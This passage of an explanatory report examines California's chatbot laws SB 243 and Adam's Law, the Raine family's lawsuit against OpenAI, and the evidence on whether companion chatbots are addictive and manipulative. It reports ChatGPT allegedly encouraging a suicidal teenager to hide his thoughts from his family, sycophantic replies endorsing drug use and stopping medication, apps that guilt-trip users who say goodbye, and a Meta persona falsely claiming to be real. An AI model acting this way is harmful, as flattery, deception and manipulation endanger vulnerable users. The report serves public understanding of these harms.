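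Padilla's tone changed within weeks, after OpenAI reached an agreement in January 2026 with Common Sense Media, the children's group that had endorsed SB 243 at its launch. The agreement covered parental controls, age verification, audits and addictive design. In his office's *Senator Padilla Applauds Progress on Chatbot Regulations*, Padilla called it "a significant breakthrough" and thanked OpenAI's leaders for their role. He still objected to putting the rules in the constitution, where they would be hard to update, and wanted the Legislature to hold public hearings instead.

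He was right that a constitution is a bad place to regulate a fast-changing technology. The chatbot law that the Legislature passed in 2026 easily cleared the two-thirds threshold in both houses, so the threshold was less of an obstacle than he feared, at least in that year's political mood.

Padilla was also pursuing two narrower bills. SB 300 would require operators to keep sexually explicit material from minors. It passed the Senate 38 to 0 and went to the Assembly, according to his office's press release *State Senate Advances Legislation Strengthening California’s Landmark Protections for Children*. SB 867, which his office announced in a separate press release, proposed a four-year pause on making and selling toys with built-in chatbots.

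### Adam's Law

Maria Raine, a therapist, came to Sacramento in April 2026 to support SB 1119 and its Assembly companion, AB 2023. At a press conference with Padilla and his co-authors, she said she was "mortified as a mother and as a therapist" that ChatGPT had known her son was suicidal and raised no alarm. Wolffe's *She says ChatGPT is responsible for her son's death* also reports her testimony to a Senate committee that day. The committee approved SB 1119 7–0, according to the Office of Senator Steve Padilla. Bauer-Kahan called what happened to Adam "not an edge case", which closely follows the wording of his parents' complaint.

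TechNet and the Chamber of Commerce opposed the new bills as well. They objected that the text could apply to adult users and defined harm too broadly. The Children's Advocacy Institute, by contrast, opposed it because it did not ban emotional manipulation designed to keep children coming back.

Padilla, Bauer-Kahan and Buffy Wicks carried the bill through the Legislature as Adam's Law. It passed the Senate 39 to 0 and the Assembly 64 to 4, and Newsom signed it on 10 September 2026. *A Victory for Children*, from Padilla's office, lists the duties the law imposes, several of which address specific complaints in the Raine case.

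| What the case exposed, on the parents' account | SB 243 | Adam's Law |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody told the parents | No duty to tell them | Notice to a parent if there is a credible threat of imminent self-harm, or if the operator knows the child has self-harmed |
| ChatGPT fostered reliance and isolated Adam | No duty | Liability for not taking reasonable measures against excessive flattery and manipulative output |
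| Long, intimate conversations | Break reminder every three hours for known minors | Time limits and limits on the chatbot's memory, which only a parent can change |
| OpenAI rushed the product out | No duty | Risk assessment before release |
| Safeguards failed without outside scrutiny | Operators report on themselves | Independent audits, with findings sent to the attorney general |

Notice to parents is the most important of these. According to Padilla's letter, ChatGPT encouraged Adam to hide his thoughts from his family. If it did, another referral shown only to him would not have informed his family, while a message to his mother would have. After the lawsuit, OpenAI had already begun offering similar notice through controls that can alert parents to a teenager in distress. The statute makes notice a legal duty, and families can sue over a breach. But some teenagers will say less to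 a chatbot that may alert their parents, and a few of them are in distress because of problems at home.

The law also requires operators to use an age signal, which should help protect children who lie about their age, a weakness of SB 243. But Padilla's summary of the law doesn't mention a duty to end dangerous conversations, and ChatGPT's failure to do so was one of the parents' central complaints. The law also covers only children, so adults who confide in ChatGPT are still protected only by SB 243.

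### The lawsuit in late 2026

The Raines almost certainly can't use either statute, since SB 243 took effect more than eight months after Adam died. Their lawsuit relies on older law and has moved slowly.

In February 2026 Judge Stephen Murphy grouped the Raine family's suit with 11 others against OpenAI as the *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*, or JCCP 5431. The San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re* (2026) records that OpenAI supported the move and Matthew Raine opposed it. He may have objected because his family had sued first and the order halted every case until a new judge could take over. According to the Tech Justice Law Project's *Case Update*, the suits all allege that GPT-4o, the version of ChatGPT that Adam used, is a defective product.

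The new judge, Ethan Schulman, began planning the litigation that summer. Swift reported from a July hearing that lawyers expected about two dozen suits to become 50 or more, and that the litigation could last years (*OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward*, 2026). In August, Schulman approved the plaintiffs' team of lead lawyers and warned them to work together without "undue disagreement or delay", according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026).

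More suits arrived in October. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) lists four new private cases likely to join the San Francisco group, and separate actions by eight state attorneys general, who accuse OpenAI of making false safety claims. By 1 December the San Francisco group had grown to 33 cases, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026).

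The main legal dispute is whether a chatbot is a product, a question Garcia's judge had also faced. OpenAI argues that ChatGPT is a service. If the court agrees, the Raines would lose their strict liability claims and would have to prove that the company was careless. Schulman does not appear to have ruled on this or set a trial date.

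## Are companion chatbots addictive and manipulative, as Padilla says?

The evidence supports Padilla's claim that companion chatbots are manipulative better than his claim that they are addictive. Researchers have found that several popular apps use guilt and curiosity to keep users from leaving. The evidence that users become dependent is mostly correlational, and the main studies did not diagnose clinical addiction.

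Padilla's wording has varied. At the bill's launch in February 2025, he accused developers of using "strategies that they know to be addictive and predatory", according to California Globe. In April he called the products' design "inherently dangerous", and in July he told reporters about the "predatory and addictive properties that we know chatbots have", according to StateScoop. He was more cautious by January 2026, when the law was in force, saying in an interview transcribed in KPBS's *State bill wants to ban toys with AI chatbots* (2026) that the software rewards interaction to a level that some might call "a little bit addictive".

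These statements combine four claims: that users become dependent, that the chatbots' design makes them so, that companies know this, and that children are most at risk. Each needs its own evidence. In everyday speech, "addictive" can mean only that something is hard to put down, but clinicians usually mean that someone has lost control of a habit and continues it despite serious harm. Psychiatry has no established diagnosis of chatbot addiction.

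### How a chatbot could keep people talking

Padilla's bill singled out variable rewards. Slot machines are the standard example, because a gambler who can't predict which pull will pay out keeps pulling. According to AI News' *A California bill that would regulate AI companion chatbots* (2025), Replika and Character.AI offer special messages, storylines and the chance to unlock rare responses or new personalities. Critics think these work similarly.

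A companion chatbot is also available at any hour and never loses patience. *AI companions are the final stage of digital addiction* (O'Donnell, 2025) quotes a podcast interview in which Replika's chief executive, Eugenia Kuyda, made this her sales pitch. If you create something that "never criticizes you" and always understands you, she asked, how can you not fall in love with it?

Sycophancy adds to the appeal. Developers train chatbots partly on which answers people like, and people tend to like being agreed with. *SB 243 (Padilla)*, a 2025 staff analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, describes a test in which a chatbot urged a taxi driver who was trying to give up methamphetamine to take some to get through the week. The test shows that sycophancy can lead to dangerous advice, but the driver was fictional, so it doesn't show how often this happens.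 General-purpose chatbots have the same problem. In spring 2025 OpenAI withdrew part of an update to GPT-4o four days after releasing it, because the new version flattered people too much. When one user said they had stopped taking their medication, it replied, "I am so proud of you."

Human-like personas may do the most to make companion chatbots addictive. O'Donnell argues that social media makes people crave approval from other people, while a companion chatbot supplies the approval itself. He also reports that researchers think people can become attached to a chatbot without believing it is human, which is another reason to doubt that SB 243's notices would weaken that attachment.

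Finally, a chatbot can discourage people from leaving. The Assembly committee's staff wrote that some chatbots send messages such as "I miss you" to users who have stopped replying.

Companies have a financial reason to do all this. Browning (2026) points out in *Stealing Hearts, and Data* that longer chats also give developers more conversation data to improve their models, so a chatbot that asks probing questions helps them in both ways.

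### Do users become dependent?

Padilla's supporters most often cited a trial that the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI published in March 2025. The researchers had 981 adults use ChatGPT for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to use text or one of two voices, and to have personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations. People who used the chatbot more each day reported more loneliness, emotional dependence and "problematic use", and less socialising.

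Although this was a randomised trial, that finding is only a correlation, because participants chose how much to use ChatGPT beyond a small daily minimum. Heavy use may have made them lonelier, or lonelier people may have used it more. Comparing the randomly assigned groups can show cause, but the differences between them were smaller and mixed. Personal conversations slightly increased loneliness compared with open-ended ones, but tended to reduce emotional dependence. The researchers measured problematic use with a questionnaire, not a clinical interview.

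The trial's participants used ChatGPT, and the researchers did not compare it with social media. Some accounts overstated the results, including StateScoop's, which said the trial showed that companion chatbots can be more addictive than social media. The California Initiative for Technology and Democracy was more careful, writing only that heavy use "was correlated with" loneliness, dependence and reduced socialising, in a letter reprinted in the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 300 (Padilla)* (2026).

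Loneliness is probably at least partly a cause of heavy use. Browning describes a Stanford survey of 1,006 students who used Replika, in which 90% said they were lonely, compared with 53% of American college students generally. Many presumably came to the app because they were already lonely.

In the same survey, more than 63% of the students said that Replika had reduced their loneliness or anxiety. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because the researchers asked current users and had no comparison group, and students who found the app useless or harmful had probably stopped using it. Experiments led by Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School offer better evidence. His team found that talking to an AI companion relieved loneliness about as much as talking to another person. But the longest experiment lasted only a week, which is too short to rule out the slow growth of dependence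 that worries Padilla.

Usage figures also suggest that companion chatbots may be addictive. O'Donnell reports that conversations with them last four times as long as those with ChatGPT, and the Assembly committee's staff, citing a statistics website, put average use of Character.AI at around two hours a day. That is a lot, but people watch television for as long without being addicted to it.

Some users very likely become dependent, and the trial gives a reason to worry about the heaviest users, but it doesn't show how common dependence is or that the chatbot caused it. Padilla's stronger claim, that companion chatbots are "uniquely addictive", has almost no support. Even Jodi Halpern, the Berkeley bioethicist whose endorsement Padilla's office published when the bill became law, said only that companion chatbots "appear to be equally or even more addictive" than social media.

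### Does the design cause it?

De Freitas and his colleagues also ran the most useful study of manipulation, released in 2025, which examined how six popular companion apps responded to 1,200 goodbyes. Among the apps that used manipulative replies, more than a third of the replies were manipulative. Some made the user feel guilty for leaving, some hinted at something the user would miss, and some ignored the goodbye. One of the six, a wellness app called Flourish, used no such tactics, which suggests that companion chatbots can be built without them.

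The team then tested similar replies on about 3,300 American adults in controlled chats. Because participants were randomly assigned to receive manipulative replies, these experiments do show cause. The most effective replies increased participants' activity after saying goodbye by up to 14 times. People stayed mainly out of curiosity or anger rather than enjoyment.

This is strong evidence for the "predatory" half of Padilla's claim, if the word means exploiting people's feelings to keep their attention. It is much weaker evidence of addiction. The experiments measured how long people stayed in a single conversation, not whether they came back every day for months or neglected their friends. Some of the tactics also made participants more inclined to stop using the app, which an addictive product should not do.

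The case against variable rewards relies more on analogy. In a letter quoted in the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 243 (Padilla)* (2025), the American Academy of Pediatrics, California wrote that companies have long used such rewards "in other digital contexts" to increase engagement. These rewards may well work in chatbots too, but a conversation differs from a slot machine, and neither the MIT trial nor the Harvard experiments tested the special messages and rare responses that critics describe.

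### Do the companies know?

Companies know that people grow attached to chatbots. In its August 2024 safety report on GPT-4o, OpenAI noted that some testers had used language suggesting a bond with the model, such as "This is our last day together." It warned that users might come to need less human contact, which could help lonely people but might harm healthy relationships, and called for more research. The committee's staff quoted an essay reporting that OpenAI's chief technology officer had said AI could become "extremely addictive".

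These warnings show that OpenAI foresaw the risk, but not that it chose design features because it knew they were addictive, which is what Padilla alleged of developers in February 2025. OpenAI also makes a general-purpose chatbot, and the evidence from companion companies is mostly marketing, such as Kuyda's remark about falling in love. One companion site told O'Donnell that its active users, most of them from Generation Z, spent more than two hours a day with its chatbots. A company that tracks such figures knows that it holds young people's attention, but it may sincerely believe that they are enjoying themselves.

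Padilla's claim about what the companies know is plausible but so far unproven. Internal company documents could settle it, but Megan Garcia's case ended before a trial could make any public. His "lab rats" remark ("guinea pigs" when he spoke to Pluribus News in April) is easier to defend, because companies released these products to teenagers before anyone had studied the long-term effects.

### Are children most at risk?

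In a national survey of 1,060 teenagers aged 13 to 17, 72% said they had used a companion chatbot. Common Sense Media published the survey in July 2025, while it was supporting SB 243. Government Technology reports that 52% used them at least a few times a month and 21% a few times a week. A third had used them for social interaction and relationships, a category that covers practising conversation as well as mental health support and flirting.

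The survey shows that Padilla's concern applies to more than a few unusual cases. But it measured use, not dependence, and nearly half of the teenagers had never used a companion chatbot or used one less than a few times a month. It did not include adults, so it can't show that children are at greater risk than adults.

The Transparency Coalition, which supported the bill, told the Assembly committee that young people are easier to draw in because their prefrontal cortex, a part of the brain involved in self-control, is still developing. This is a sensible reason for caution, but the MIT trial and the Harvard experiments involved only adults, so they don't show whether young people are more susceptible.

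Some of the worst reported cases also involve adults. Browning describes Thongbue Wongbandue, a 76-year-old from New Jersey who had cognitive problems after a stroke. A Meta chatbot with the persona of a young woman repeatedly assured him she was real and gave him an address in New York. He died after a fall on his way to meet her. The Assembly committee's staff described a Belgian father in his thirties who died by suicide after a chatbot reportedly encouraged him. Halpern also mentioned older people with cognitive impairment and people with delusional disorders.

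Children are probably more vulnerable than the average adult, but it is much less clear whether they are more vulnerable than a lonely adult with dementia or a delusional disorder. Padilla's phrase "vulnerable users" fits the evidence better than a claim about children alone.

### The engagement clause

The original bill tried to deal with addiction directly. CalMatters' *SB 243* (2025), which reproduces every version of the text, shows that the draft of 30 January required operators to take reasonable steps to stop chatbots from rewarding minors on an unpredictable schedule, or from "encouraging increased engagement" and more frequent use or replies among them. Padilla extended the clause to users of every age on 28 March, the date given in BillSponsor's *California Senate Bill 243* (2025).

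The second part was very broad. A maths tutor that ends its answer by offering another practice problem encourages engagement, and so does a chatbot that asks a distressed user to keep talking until help arrives. In July, the Assembly committee's staff read the clause more narrowly, as a rule against rewards or emotional cues at unpredictable times, such as an unprompted "I miss you". That rule would have been better, but the clause wasn't written that way.

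The Electronic Frontier Foundation objected that the clause restricted speech. It argued that courts would apply strict scrutiny, under which a law stands only if it serves a compelling government interest and restricts no more speech than necessary. It doubted that chatbot addiction was "of such a magnitude" that the state should stop all users, "especially adults", from using chatbots designed this way.

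When asked about the First Amendment objection at his April press conference, Padilla replied, "I don't see the First Amendment issue, personally." That barely answers the objection. He could have argued that the timing of a reward is product design, not a message, so courts might apply a less demanding test. This argument would have worked fairly well for variable rewards but badly for "I miss you", which is objectionable because of what it expresses. The law was also unsettled, and a month later the judge in Garcia's case declined to decide whether a chatbot's output is speech.

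The foundation was right about adults. Evidence of widespread addiction among them was thin in April 2025 and still is, and Padilla had made the clause harder to defend by widening it in March. Experimental evidence would have supported a narrower ban on guilt-tripping people who try to leave, though the Harvard team released its results too late to influence the first drafts.

### How the clause disappeared

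The clause stayed in the bill for most of the legislative session. California Assembly Committee on Appropriations' *SB 243 (Padilla)* (2025) still listed it on 20 August, and Senator Padilla's office still promoted it in its letter a week later. The amendments of 4 September deleted it.

The California Legislature's analysis for the final Assembly vote lists the main recent amendments, including the end of third-party audits and the exemptions for smart speakers and video games, but not the removal of the engagement clause. It still describes the bill as an attempt to address "emotional manipulation risks". The California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 243* (2025) acknowledges that the amendments "significantly narrow" the bill, yet reprints the Electronic Frontier Foundation's objection to a clause that was no longer in it.

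Nobody seems to have explained publicly why this clause was cut. Josh Becker, the bill's co-author, defended the cuts in general, telling TechCrunch, in remarks that AI News reproduced, that the bill now addressed the harms without requiring things that were technically impossible or "just a lot of paperwork for nothing". That fairly describes some reporting duties, but it is a poor reason to let chatbots keep using variable rewards, since a company that designs a reward schedule can also remove it.

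Padilla gave political reasons for the amendments. "We need the legislature's support," he said in a statement carried by KFI AM 640's *Advocates Criticize Changes to AI Chatbot Safety Bill* (2025), adding that the bill had to be workable and that the governor had to sign it. According to CalMatters (2025), the amendments won over one opponent, the Computer and Communications Industry Association. The trade group had fought the bill since the spring but ended up supporting it because it avoided "an overbroad ban on AI products".

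Padilla also lost several allies over the amendments. Tech Oversight California withdrew its support on 7 September. In her letter to him, *SB 243*, Haworth (2025) gave four reasons: weaker notices and protections for minors, new exemptions, the removal of audits, and the delay of reporting until July 2027. She did not mention the engagement clause. She later called the amended bill "worse than doing nothing", which is hard to accept, since it still required a crisis protocol and let injured people sue.

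The California branch of the American Academy of Pediatrics also withdrew its support, according to KFI AM 640. It had praised the bill's limits on variable rewards in April, so their removal may have contributed to the decision. Common Sense Media had endorsed the bill in February, partly because it restricted "engagement tactics harmful to minors", but switched its support to Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's stricter AB 1064. The Transparency Coalition continued to support Padilla and called the law "an important first step".

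The break reminder for known minors was the closest thing to a rule against compulsive use in SB 243 after the amendments. California did not legislate against manipulative chatbot design until Adam's Law in September 2026.
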